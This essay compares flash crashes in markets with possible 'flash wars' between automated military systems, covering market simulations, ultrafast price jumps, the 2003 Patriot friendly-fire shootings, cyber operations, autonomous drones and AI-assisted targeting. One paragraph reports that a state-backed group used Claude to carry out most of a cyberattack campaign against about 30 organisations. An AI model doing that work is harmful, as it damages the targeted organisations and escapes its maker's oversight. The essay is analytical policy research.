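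In this model, crashes required the speed gap, and the traders' destabilising habits were harmless without it. Such a gap can arise without computers. *Agent-based Model for Crisis Liquidity Dynamics* (Bookstaber and Paddrik, 2015) describes the same problem in the 1987 crash, when people who needed to trade immediately faced buyers and sellers who took longer to decide. The comparable military gap would be between the systems that react to each other and the commanders able to restrain them.

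In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) simulated the E-mini market in 100-millisecond steps, with a copy of the fund's selling algorithm. The algorithm triggered a crash, which was shallower when fundamental traders acted more often. The crash's depth also depended on the seller's share of volume and the market makers' holding limits, but raising either did not always make the crash worse. In separate runs, a trader that caused sudden price spikes set off much smaller crashes. These showed no obvious change when fundamental traders acted more or less often, perhaps because they ended too quickly.

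Fundamental value has a stabilising role in all these models. To test it, Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, gradually weakened its influence on the traders who supply offers. They place their orders around a reference price

*r* = *aV* + (1 − *a*)*P*,

where *V* is the asset's fundamental value, *P* its current price and *a* the strength of the anchor. Suppose the value is 1,000 and the price has fallen to 950. With *a* = 1, new offers cluster around 1,000 and pull the price back up. With *a* = 0 they cluster around 950, and nothing does.

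Novotny simulated a burst of selling in a fully anchored market. One side of the order book was empty for most of the burst, but the price then returned to exactly 1,000. In a market with no anchor, the book kept emptying long after the burst ended.

In the same study, Novotny tested whether nervous market makers could start a crisis by themselves, linking a calm market to a stressed one through market makers that served both. In one version, a single market maker cut its offers in the calm market by 64%. In another, the number of active market makers fell from ten to about six and a half. The calm market had fewer offers but no crisis. None of the six kinds of link Novotny tried passed stress between the markets, however weak the anchor.

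This seems to conflict with two of the other models, but differences in design may explain why. In the Bank of England model, the fundamental trader acts slowly, so almost nothing ties the price to fundamental value in the first moments of a fall. In Paulin and colleagues' model, a fund that loses money on one asset has to sell others, while Novotny acknowledges leaving out a link between markets through traders who borrow to hold positions in both.

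Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, removed the outside shock and added 30 investors who had borrowed to buy the asset. Leverage here means total holdings divided by the investor's own money. An investor with leverage *λ*, whose own money must stay above a fraction *m* of the holdings, must start selling after a price fall of

*B* = (1/*λ* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With *λ* = 8 and *m* = 10%, *B* is 2.8%. With *λ* = 10 and *m* = 7.5%, it is 2.7%. The two settings produced almost identical crises, with one side of the book empty 38.8% of the time in the first and 39.0% in the second. The distance the price could fall before somebody had to sell mattered most, whichever combination of borrowing and lending rules set it.

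With a full anchor, investors with leverage of 8 never had to sell. With a very weak anchor and 30% of orders following the trend, the same leverage produced a crisis that did not occur without leverage. There was no crisis without trend-following, but when 50% of orders followed the trend, they could empty the order book without any borrowing. Whether each factor is necessary for a crisis therefore depends on the strength of the others.

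The change from calm to crisis was also gradual. As Novotny weakened the anchor from 0.30 to 0.05, the share of runs with a crisis rose from 25% to 100%. A rough measure of how strongly forced sales triggered one another never exceeded 0.45, where 1 would mark runaway growth. The sharp boundary in Paulin and colleagues' model is therefore not a general feature of simulated crises. Novotny identifies a crisis by an empty side of the order book, and without an anchor the price drifts up as often as down, so these crises are not flash crashes in the usual sense.

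### What a simulated crash can prove

A simulation that produces a crash shows that the conditions built into it are enough to cause one. If a simulated market of simple traders crashes without bad news, a malfunction or a malicious trader, then crashes do not require any of these. This supports the first claim in the flash-war argument, that interacting algorithms can produce results nobody intended.

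A model that reproduces a crash is weak evidence about what caused a particular one, because very different rules can produce a similar fall and recovery, and a price chart alone can't show which cause was at work. In Jacob Leal and colleagues' model, the crash occurs when a few random choices coincide. In the E-mini models, a large seller uses up the offers to buy, and in the Bank of England model, the stabilising trader arrives too late.

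Market models are usually judged realistic if they reproduce the main statistical regularities of real markets. Jacob Leal and colleagues found that their model did this both with and without fast traders, so the test can't resolve the dispute over those traders' role.

Records of who traded are more helpful for testing the models. In Jacob Leal and colleagues' simulated crashes, the fast traders' orders were overwhelmingly to sell. During the real fall in 2010, high-frequency traders bought slightly more than they sold. The model therefore describes the 2010 crash poorly, though it may describe how some other market could crash. The E-mini models come closer, partly because their designers copied the traders' habits from that day's records. A fairer test would be to predict something about a crash that the modellers had not used to build the model.

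The simulations are even less informative about how often real crashes happen. An average of 8.8 crashes in 1,200 minutes is one every two and a quarter hours, and no major stock market crashes that often. The comparison with zero crashes is still meaningful because both figures come from the same artificial market. In the models where a large seller triggers the crash, the modeller decides when that seller appears, so these models cannot be used to estimate crash frequency.

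After reviewing much of this research, Gao and colleagues wrote that the exact causes of flash crashes "are still not clear", even though researchers have had records of every trade. Anyone simulating a flash war has no such records and must guess how many systems would take part, what would trigger them and how quickly they would respond.

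## Ultrafast price jumps: crowded strategies or thin markets

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted long enough for people at trading firms to notice it and decide what to do. The prices of individual shares can move much faster. On 4 November 2009 shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, and on 1 October 2010 shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26% in the same time. Jumps like these are an obvious place to check whether trading programs trigger one another's trades faster than anyone can follow.

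By the usual definition, which comes from the market data company Nanex, an ultrafast extreme event is a price move of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten price changes in the same direction. It can be a rise or a fall, and the price need not recover. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, followed prices for 100 trades after each event in 2007 and 2008. In about a quarter of the events, the price had almost recovered after a single trade, but in some 30% it recovered less than a fifth of the change. Many of these events are therefore not flash crashes in the strict sense.

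### A change at about one second

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) found 18,520 ultrafast price jumps between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. Very short jumps were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000.

The sizes of the events also seemed to follow different patterns above and below one second. Over longer periods, large price changes roughly follow a power law, in which every doubling of size makes a change rarer by the same factor. If moves of over 2% are a quarter as common as moves of over 1%, then moves of over 4% are a quarter as common as moves of over 2%. Johnson and Zhao's *Brave new world*, a review for the UK government, reports that events lasting more than a second fitted a power law well, scoring 0.97 for falls and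 0.91 for rises on a test where a value near zero would rule one out. It found no evidence of a power law for events lasting less than a second.

People typically need about a second to notice something and react to it. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues therefore interpreted the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

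The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but the price data did not identify the traders. There were also far fewer events above one second, and a small sample is less likely to fail this kind of test.

### How agents crowd into the same strategies

To explain the shift, Johnson and colleagues used an agent-based model in which *N* agents repeatedly choose whether to buy or sell. All of them see whether each of the last *m* price changes was up or down. If *m* = 2, there are four possible histories, and a strategy assigns "buy" or "sell" to each. Many strategies are nearly identical, so the modellers counted only 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> as different, or 8 in this case.

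Each agent receives a few strategies at random, tracks how well each would have done recently, and follows the best. If none has done well enough, the agent does not trade. The price then moves in proportion to the difference between the number of buyers and the number of sellers.

A strategy scores points for being in the minority, so an agent does better by trading against the crowd. Suppose an agent orders one share at an advertised price of 10. If most others are selling, the price drops to 9 before the purchase goes through, and the agent can later sell at 10 for a profit. If most others are buying, the agent pays 11 and loses money.

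This becomes difficult when there are few strategies to choose from, because many agents will have the same best one. Suppose *m* = 3 and agents using the most popular strategies sell after three falls in a row. Once three falls occur, these agents all sell, without any plan to act together or any news, and the price falls again. The last three changes are still falls, so they sell again. Their strategies lose a point each round because the agents using them were in the majority, and the slide ends when those strategies no longer outscore the others.

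The crucial quantity is the ratio of strategies to agents. Writing *S* for the number of strategies, 2<sup>*m*+1</sup>, Johnson and colleagues derived formulas for the typical size of price changes, *σ*. If *S* is less than *N* and each agent has two strategies, *σ* is at least

*σ* = (*N* / √(3*S*)) × √(1 − 1/*S*²),

and at most about 1.4 times that. If *S* is greater than *N*, it is roughly

*σ* = √(*N*(1 − *N*/*S*)).

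For 1,000 agents, these give:

| Price changes remembered (*m*) | Strategies (*S*) | Agents per strategy | Typical price change (*σ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 62.5 | at least 144 |
| 5 | 64 | 15.6 | at least 72 |
| 7 | 256 | 3.9 | at least 36 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.5 | about 23 |

If the agents tossed coins instead, the figure would be about 32. With 16 strategies, price changes are more than four times as large as chance would produce, but with 2,048 they are smaller than chance would produce because the agents mostly avoid one another.

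The formulas assume that nearly every agent trades at every step, and they disagree at the boundary between the two regimes. With 1,024 agents and 1,024 strategies, the first gives 18 and the second gives zero. They are therefore a poor guide to how sudden the change between regimes should be, even though the modellers were trying to explain a sudden change.

The argument for applying the model to real markets is that very fast algorithms must be simple. A program that has to decide in a few milliseconds can't consult much history, so *m* is small and there are few strategies. Human traders add variety, partly because they can override their programs. The argument is plausible, but nobody has counted the strategies in use in a real market or measured *m*. Johnson and Zhao acknowledged that the resemblance between the model's prices and real prices does not prove the model correct.

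### One order in a thin market

A single decision to trade can produce ten price changes. In the earlier 300-share example, one order traded at three prices after the market maker left. A larger order can trade at a dozen prices, each recorded as a separate trade, and the result would look like a rapid series of sales.

Braun and colleagues looked for signs of this in 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares from 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that many small orders would move the best available price in small steps, while one large order would move it in a single jump. In 57% of falls and 60% of rises, they found a jump of at least 0.5%, which they attributed to one order. In 40% of falls and 45% of rises, a single jump met the 0.8% threshold on its own.

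The higher figures don't quite establish that 60% of the events were each caused by a single order, though they are sometimes read that way. The average event moved the price by about 1.5%, so a jump of 0.5% could leave most of the move unexplained. The data were also time-stamped only to the second, which makes it hard to see what happened within an event.

A "large" order here means one that moved the price a lot, and how far an order moves the price depends on how many offers are waiting. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008 and Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books for the two and found that Goldman's had many prices at which nobody was offering to trade, while Apple's was densely filled.

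Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with more precise timing, using 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze. In a short squeeze, traders who have sold borrowed shares in the hope of a fall have to buy them back as the price rises, which pushes it up further. Without those 444 events, the 2021 total is 1,017. The two samples also had only 81 shares in common, so the counts are weak evidence of whether markets had become more prone to such jumps.

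The stronger evidence for thin markets is that the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the price began to jump, a sign that offers were already scarce. The largest jumps also tended to follow little trading, whereas hot-potato trading in 2010 produced enormous volume. Most events came soon after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when traders add or remove many offers.

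Henrichs and colleagues think that cancelled offers leave gaps in the order book, and that an ordinary order then moves the price across a gap. They concluded that the events are "liquidity-driven" and that chains of fast reactions are not needed to explain them. But they had data only on trades and best prices, not the full order book, so they could not observe the cancellations directly. They also did not exclude other causes.

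### Rules that send orders past better prices

A market can also be thin on one exchange while buyers are waiting on others. An investor-protection rule generally stops a US exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one shown on another. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the next-best ones.

Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00. The next buyers on A offer $9.80 and then $9.50, while B has a second buyer, for 1,000 shares, at $9.99. A seller can send 100 shares to B to satisfy the rule and 500 to A with an instruction to trade immediately, called an intermarket sweep order. The order on A fills at prices down to $9.50, although B still has a buyer at $9.99.

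In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon examined 5,140 ultrafast events in four turbulent months of 2008 and 2010. They attributed 68% to sweep orders and another 5% to exchanges' automatic routing of orders, and left the rest unclassified. In one event, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, and 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweep orders.

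Johnson and colleagues had doubted that regulation was to blame, because rises and falls were about equally common and a rule aimed at falling prices would not produce both. That argument does not apply to sweep orders, which can buy as well as sell. The marking shows how orders were sent but not how many traders sent them. Several programs reacting to the same signal could all have sent sweeps. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders because the events were so fast and because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders themselves, but they had no data on who was trading.

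They also found signs that machines were withdrawing their offers. In 38% of events, the best displayed offers vanished without trading, apparently because their owners cancelled them faster than the public data feed could report. This makes it harder to separate thin markets from fast reactions as explanations, since a market may be thin because programs have just reacted to one another by pulling their offers. In the minute after an event, the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24% to 0.58%. One jump may therefore make another more likely, which would help explain why Henrichs and colleagues found events in clusters.

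### What fast traders do during extreme moves

Evidence from data that identify high-frequency traders is mixed. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that these traders usually absorbed other people's orders during large price moves, and found little evidence that they caused the moves. According to *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), a doctoral thesis by team member Sokolov, they studied the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves in 40 large companies' shares during 2008 and 2009, using data in which the Nasdaq exchange had labelled the trades of 26 high-frequency firms.

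In an average move, the firms' immediate orders added a net 2,296 shares in the direction of the move, but their standing offers absorbed 2,539, so overall they traded 243 shares against it. When only one company's share price was moving sharply, they traded a net 1,296 shares against the move. When two or more were moving sharply at once, the firms instead traded with the move, by an average of 549 shares per company. Sokolov suggests that holding many falling stocks at once brings firms up against their own risk limits.

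Ten-second totals can't show what traders did during an event that lasts 25 milliseconds. High-frequency traders could push a price down in the first tenth of a second and buy for the rest of the period, and the totals would show them helping. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in 1.5-second windows for 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. High-frequency traders made extreme moves significantly worse, and other traders helped prices recover, though the paper still called the fast traders' behaviour around these crashes "ambiguous". The finding that fast traders cushion price moves therefore shouldn't be applied to ultrafast events.

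### Evidence for machines provoking one another

The thin-market explanation works best for a jump in a single share. Braun and colleagues recorded eight ultrafast falls within one second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, in the shares of six energy companies on several exchanges. No single order for one company's shares could have caused all eight. The cause could have been a trader selling a group of shares, or many programs responding to a drop in the oil price or to one another. Such coincidences were uncommon, since about 91% of the seconds with any event had only one.

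Larger joint crashes also seem to involve different shares. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, found that when a few shares crash together, most are thinly traded, but that large joint crashes centre on big, heavily traded companies. A lack of standing offers in normal times explains these large crashes less convincingly.

Johnson's *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) describes the most direct example of programs misleading one another, a half-second of trading in the oil company Suncor. Reports of earlier trades reached the public data feed late and in three batches. The price changed direction a few milliseconds after the first batch, swung widely after the second, and collapsed after the third. Johnson interprets this as slower programs mistaking each batch of old trades for a burst of new activity and trading on it. This is one selected case,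 and the timing alone doesn't show which programs were responding or why.

Better evidence of interaction would require records that identify each trader and are precise enough to show that one program changed its orders because of another's, and that the other then responded to the change. Without such records, ultrafast events are much better evidence that automated systems can do damage before a person could react than that they do so by provoking one another. The military counterpart of a large order in a thin market is a single weapon that does great harm before anyone can stop it. This harm doesn't depend on an opposing machine's response, and better control of that one weapon could prevent it.

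## Which military systems meet each other at machine speed

A flash war could happen only if opposing systems triggered one another and each exchange finished before a person could step in. Many military systems are fast enough, but very few of the fast ones set off an automatic reply.

### Round time and feedback

Round time is how long one side takes to notice and respond to what the other has done. It has four parts: sensing, deciding, physical travel and effect. Automation mostly shortens the deciding, so the share of round time it saves depends on how long the other three parts take.

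Suppose each side in a missile exchange needs one minute to detect an attack, ten minutes to decide on a reply and 20 minutes for its missiles to arrive. A reply takes 31 minutes, or 21 if a computer makes the decision almost instantly. In a computer network, detection might take one second and the reply might arrive in a tenth of a second. Cutting the same ten-minute decision to a tenth of a second makes that reply about 500 times faster.

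Travel time does not always slow an exchange, though, because the length of each round depends on which event triggers each system. A system that responds when a missile lands has to wait 20 minutes, but one programmed to respond to the flash of a launch can fire almost at once. Two launch-triggered systems could fire everything they have while the first missiles were still in the air.

Feedback occurs when one side's automated reaction triggers the other side's system. There is usually no feedback when a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, because the attacker's officers, rather than a machine, decide whether to launch another.

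The times in this table are rough figures based on typical speeds and distances.

| Systems | Typical time | What an automated reaction sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Ship defences against a low-flying missile | 30 to 90 seconds; under 10 for a last-ditch gun | Nothing automatic |
| Patriot against a short-range ballistic missile | One to a few minutes | Nothing automatic |
| Active protection on a tank | Under half a second | Nothing automatic |
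| Jammers against radars and radios | Millionths to thousandths of a second | A change of signal, which the jammer may follow |
| Cyberattack and cyber defence | Under a second to minutes | Usually a blocked connection; sometimes another automated attempt |
| Attack drones and interceptor drones | Seconds during the final approach | A dodge or a turn, if both steer themselves |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Seconds to turn, tens of seconds for a missile | Possibly a return shot |
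| Satellites | Minutes to days for physical moves | Usually a decision by controllers on the ground |
| AI-assisted targeting with human approval | Minutes to days | A decision by enemy commanders |

### Defences that answer an incoming weapon

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second may first appear on a ship's radar about 27 kilometres away, 90 seconds before impact. The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radars, computers and interceptor missiles, can carry out the whole engagement automatically. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, fires at missiles that get within about two kilometres, and has under seven seconds to stop them. Active protection systems on vehicles act even faster. A rocket fired at a tank from 100 metres away arrives in about 0.4 seconds, so the system has to detect and destroy it without crew input.

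People decide in advance when to switch on automated air and missile defences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that countries have had these systems since at least the 1980s but have not used the automated modes widely in combat. The systems easily meet the condition on speed, but they fail the condition on feedback as long as they hit their intended targets, because a destroyed missile or rocket cannot respond.

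That could change if an automated defence shot down an aircraft that wasn't attacking. The other side would have a new reason to fight, and its own systems nearby might register an attack. The best combat evidence on how often such defences make this mistake comes from the US Army's Patriot.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's review of the shootings.

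Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is much more crowded and objects are easier to confuse.

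The first shooting happened in the early hours of 23 March, as a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were written to cover the many such missiles around the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment should have answered the battery's electronic query with a coded "friend", but it had a fault that the crew didn't know about.

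The soldiers had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The inquiry found that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

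Commanders then left Patriot in automatic mode but tried to add a safeguard by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a launch. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

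Even a very reliable system might have made errors under these conditions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. The 60 Patriot units could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were three million sightings, and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million, it would make about three such mistakes. The board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews did not face.

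The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18% of Patriot engagements, or two out of 11. That error rate was high, but 11 engagements are too few to predict much from about how Patriot would do in another war.

Neither shooting involved one machine provoking another. The Tornado's crew did nothing in response to Patriot, and the track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was false. A third incident came closer: a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board explained that those firing believed the battery belonged to the enemy. Patriot's targeting did prompt the shot, but a pilot was flying the F-16 and the exchange went no further.

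The shootings also suggest that slow human reactions are not the whole problem. A minute is ample time to press a button or decide not to, but it may be far too short to find a reason to doubt the computer, especially for a crew with poor communications and training that discouraged doubt. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Better training would help, but Hawley was not sure that any training could prepare people to watch a machine for hours, notice a rare error and step in correctly.

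After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley noted that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, because asking permission often takes longer than a missile's flight allows.

### Electronic warfare and cyber operations

Electronic warfare is the clearest existing case of opposing machines that react to each other. A radar changes frequency to escape a jammer, the jammer detects the new frequency and follows, and the radar changes again. Radio waves cross 50 kilometres in about 0.17 milliseconds, so many rounds can pass before an operator notices.

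The usual damage from a jamming contest is a lost signal. The contest becomes more dangerous if it triggers weapons, such as missiles that automatically attack whatever is transmitting. But those missiles have to fly to their targets, so the violence would unfold far more slowly than the contest over frequencies.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that automation would take over sooner in cyber operations than in physical combat, because software works in its own environment and both attackers and defenders gain from reacting first. He said that some Russian cyberattacks had taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

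In those attacks, as in older ones, only one side acted at machine speed. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, could spread through networks cut off from the internet, where its makers could not direct it. Conficker, another malicious program, spread across the internet by itself at machine speed. It came in a series of versions as defenders fought it, but people designed each one, so the contest between attackers and defenders moved only as fast as the programmers worked.

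AI has since taken over more of the attacker's work. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second, and people made only a few key decisions in each campaign. The response was largely human, and Anthropic's investigators took about ten days to work out the extent of the operation.

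For a cyber flash war, the response would also have to be automatic, and it would have to trigger another attack by the attacker's software. Most automated defences block a connection or isolate a computer. An attacker's program may then try another way in, but this feedback loop stays within the network under attack. In Velez-Green's scenario, defences strike back at the attacker's country, which would require a government to let software retaliate abroad. The software would also have to identify the attacker correctly, even though attackers commonly work through other people's computers.

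Scharre also suggested that defenders may hesitate to use an unpredictable AI on their own networks, where it might identify the staff as a security weakness and lock them out. Attackers can take more risks because it isn't their network. This could leave attacks more automated than defences for some time, which would be bad for defenders but would make a runaway exchange less likely.

A fast cyber clash could still lead to a slower war. If an automated attack strayed into computers that warn of nuclear strikes, the other side might think a first strike was coming. People who had no part in the cyber exchange would then have minutes to decide what to do.

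### Drones, aircraft and satellites

Both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves at the end of an attack. Usually an operator chooses a target on a video screen and the drone locks on to it, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this method as the only large-scale use of machine vision in such attacks until now.

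The newspaper reported that Russia had gone further on 6 July 2026, when its drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it then chose a final target by itself. Its software could recognise objects such as propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

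The strongest evidence for autonomy is that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code that indicated which kinds of target the drone would attack. The account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. The newspaper's pictures do not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, but reporters saw two similar drones and photographed the computers in them.

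Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts think the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. They may not have been the first such deaths in the war. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a New Scientist report, based on a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, about a test roughly two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

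A drone like this lengthens the time between the last human decision and the explosion. *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* (C4ISRNET, 2018) puts that gap at about 90 minutes for a cruise missile, and a longer gap gives circumstances more time to change. The Zaporizhzhia drone also made a choice during the gap. This is a serious loss of control, but there was no feedback because the target, a petrol station, could not respond. The six or so drones in the group sent no radio signals, so they could not have coordinated by radio as the swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario would.

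Both sides in the war adapt to each other quickly, but engineers do much of the adapting, and each round takes weeks or months. Jamming made remote control of drones unreliable, so designers added automatic guidance. Defenders then looked for ways to stop drones that don't need a radio link.

Interceptor drones could shorten the cycle to perhaps a second. If an attack drone dodges whenever it detects an interceptor, and the interceptor adjusts its course by itself, the two form a feedback loop. The loop ends when one hits the other or they lose contact. It would spread only if other systems nearby treated the collision as an attack and joined in.

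Uncrewed combat aircraft could create a more dangerous loop because they can carry weapons that reach targets beyond the first encounter. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. If both aircraft have the authority to return fire without human approval, each could launch several missiles before a distant commander understood what was happening. No two such aircraft are publicly known to have fought each other, and governments can still decide whether to grant that authority.

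Physical exchanges involving satellites are rarely fast. A missile from the ground needs several minutes to reach a low orbit, and one satellite may take hours or days to approach another. Jammers can disrupt a satellite's signals almost instantly, but this is another case of the loop between jammers and receivers, and it raises the same question of what else the loop triggers.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

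In the US war with Iran that began in February 2026, most of the extra speed came from choosing targets faster. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that analyses intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every three minutes over the month.

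These averages don't mean that someone approved a strike in 86 seconds, because many people work at once and staff can prepare targets long before a war. Defense One (2026) describes the usual process, in which intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit. Specialists match targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, planners draw up a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders for aircrews. Maven shortens at least some of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select the targets.

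Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said that AI could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions, DefenseScoop reported. The number of strikes grew by much less. Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The comparison is loose because the two campaigns differed in many ways, but the result is what one would expect if aircraft, bombs and crews limit the pace of strikes once the paperwork speeds up.

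Maven does not meet the feedback condition because it recommends targets to people, and Iranian commanders decide how to respond. A slower loop runs through people on both sides, since US forces can pick new targets as Iran tries to rebuild. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US officials value speed in "selecting and reselecting targets" because it keeps Iranian forces from recovering.

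Human approval may still be weak protection. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Much of the concern comes from a US strike on a school in Minab, where a UN mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so AI's role remained unclear.

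If Petraeus is right, the case resembles the loss of the Tornado, where people had the authority to refuse but approved a mistake. More time might have helped, but only if someone had used it to check the target against better information.

### How soon this could change

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre broke his forecast of several decades into stages. He thought militaries would probably use autonomous weapons in isolated cases within five to ten years, and that small swarms might follow in 15 to 20. Large-scale combat too fast for people to manage might take 30 or 40 years. The reported strike in Zaporizhzhia fits the early end of the first forecast.

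He thought the biggest obstacle was adoption. Militaries have to buy new systems through slow bureaucracies, work out how to use them and overcome resistance from people whose roles would change. A long war can speed this up, as Ukraine shows, because armies quickly learn what works. Peacetime forces have less evidence of what works and more reason to wait.

Even fully automated forces would need time to move. Scharre estimated that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and that an exchange might last several hours. A ground invasion would still take days or weeks. Automatic replies to launches could make the decisions take much less time, as in the example of two systems that respond to a flash, but they could not supply more missiles once the launchers were empty.

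A faster attack also does not necessarily end the war sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

Scharre's more immediate worry was an incident between autonomous boats or aircraft in a disputed area such as the South China Sea. Each government might struggle to tell whether the other had intended it, and leaders might feel pressure to look strong. But he doubted such an incident would cause a full-scale war unless leaders were already looking for an excuse to fight one.

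## Chains of automated military response as feedback loops

Two opposing automated forces would reproduce some of the conditions behind the 2010 flash crash, but they would have no equivalent of the patient buyers who eventually ended it.

| In the market | Nearest military counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The level of violence | Each side has its own estimate of it |
| A trader's holding limit | Ammunition, or the number of targets a defence can engage at once | A trader at its limit sells; a launcher at its limit falls silent |
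| Trading volume, used as a signal | A count of radar contacts, launches or network intrusions | Traders may read high volume as reassuring; a high count looks like danger |
| A market maker that withdraws | A defence that shuts down, runs out or is destroyed | The enemy is trying to make this happen |
| A patient buyer | None; the closest is a force that holds its fire | Restraint earns no profit |

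Everyone in a market can see the same price, and when it falls too far, the low price attracts buyers. In a military conflict, the two sides can disagree about how much violence is occurring, and a rise in violence doesn't create a similar incentive to reverse it.

Capacity limits also work differently in markets and in combat. A trader that reaches its limit sells, which pushes the price down further, but a missile battery that runs out of missiles stops firing, so limited ammunition can slow an escalation. However, fear of losing weapons can make a side fire early, as in Altmann and Sauer's swarm scenario. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly expect governments to accept riskier automation if they fear losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike.

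The most serious difference is that automated military escalation has no equivalent of the patient buyer. Someone who bought E-minis at the bottom on 6 May 2010 could sell them about 20 minutes later for about 6% more. The prospect of profit was enough to end the fall, and it took only a few people with money who thought the price was wrong. A commander who thinks an attack is a false alarm and holds fire gets no such reward. Both sides benefit from the peace if the commander is right, but the commander's own side takes the losses if the attack is real.

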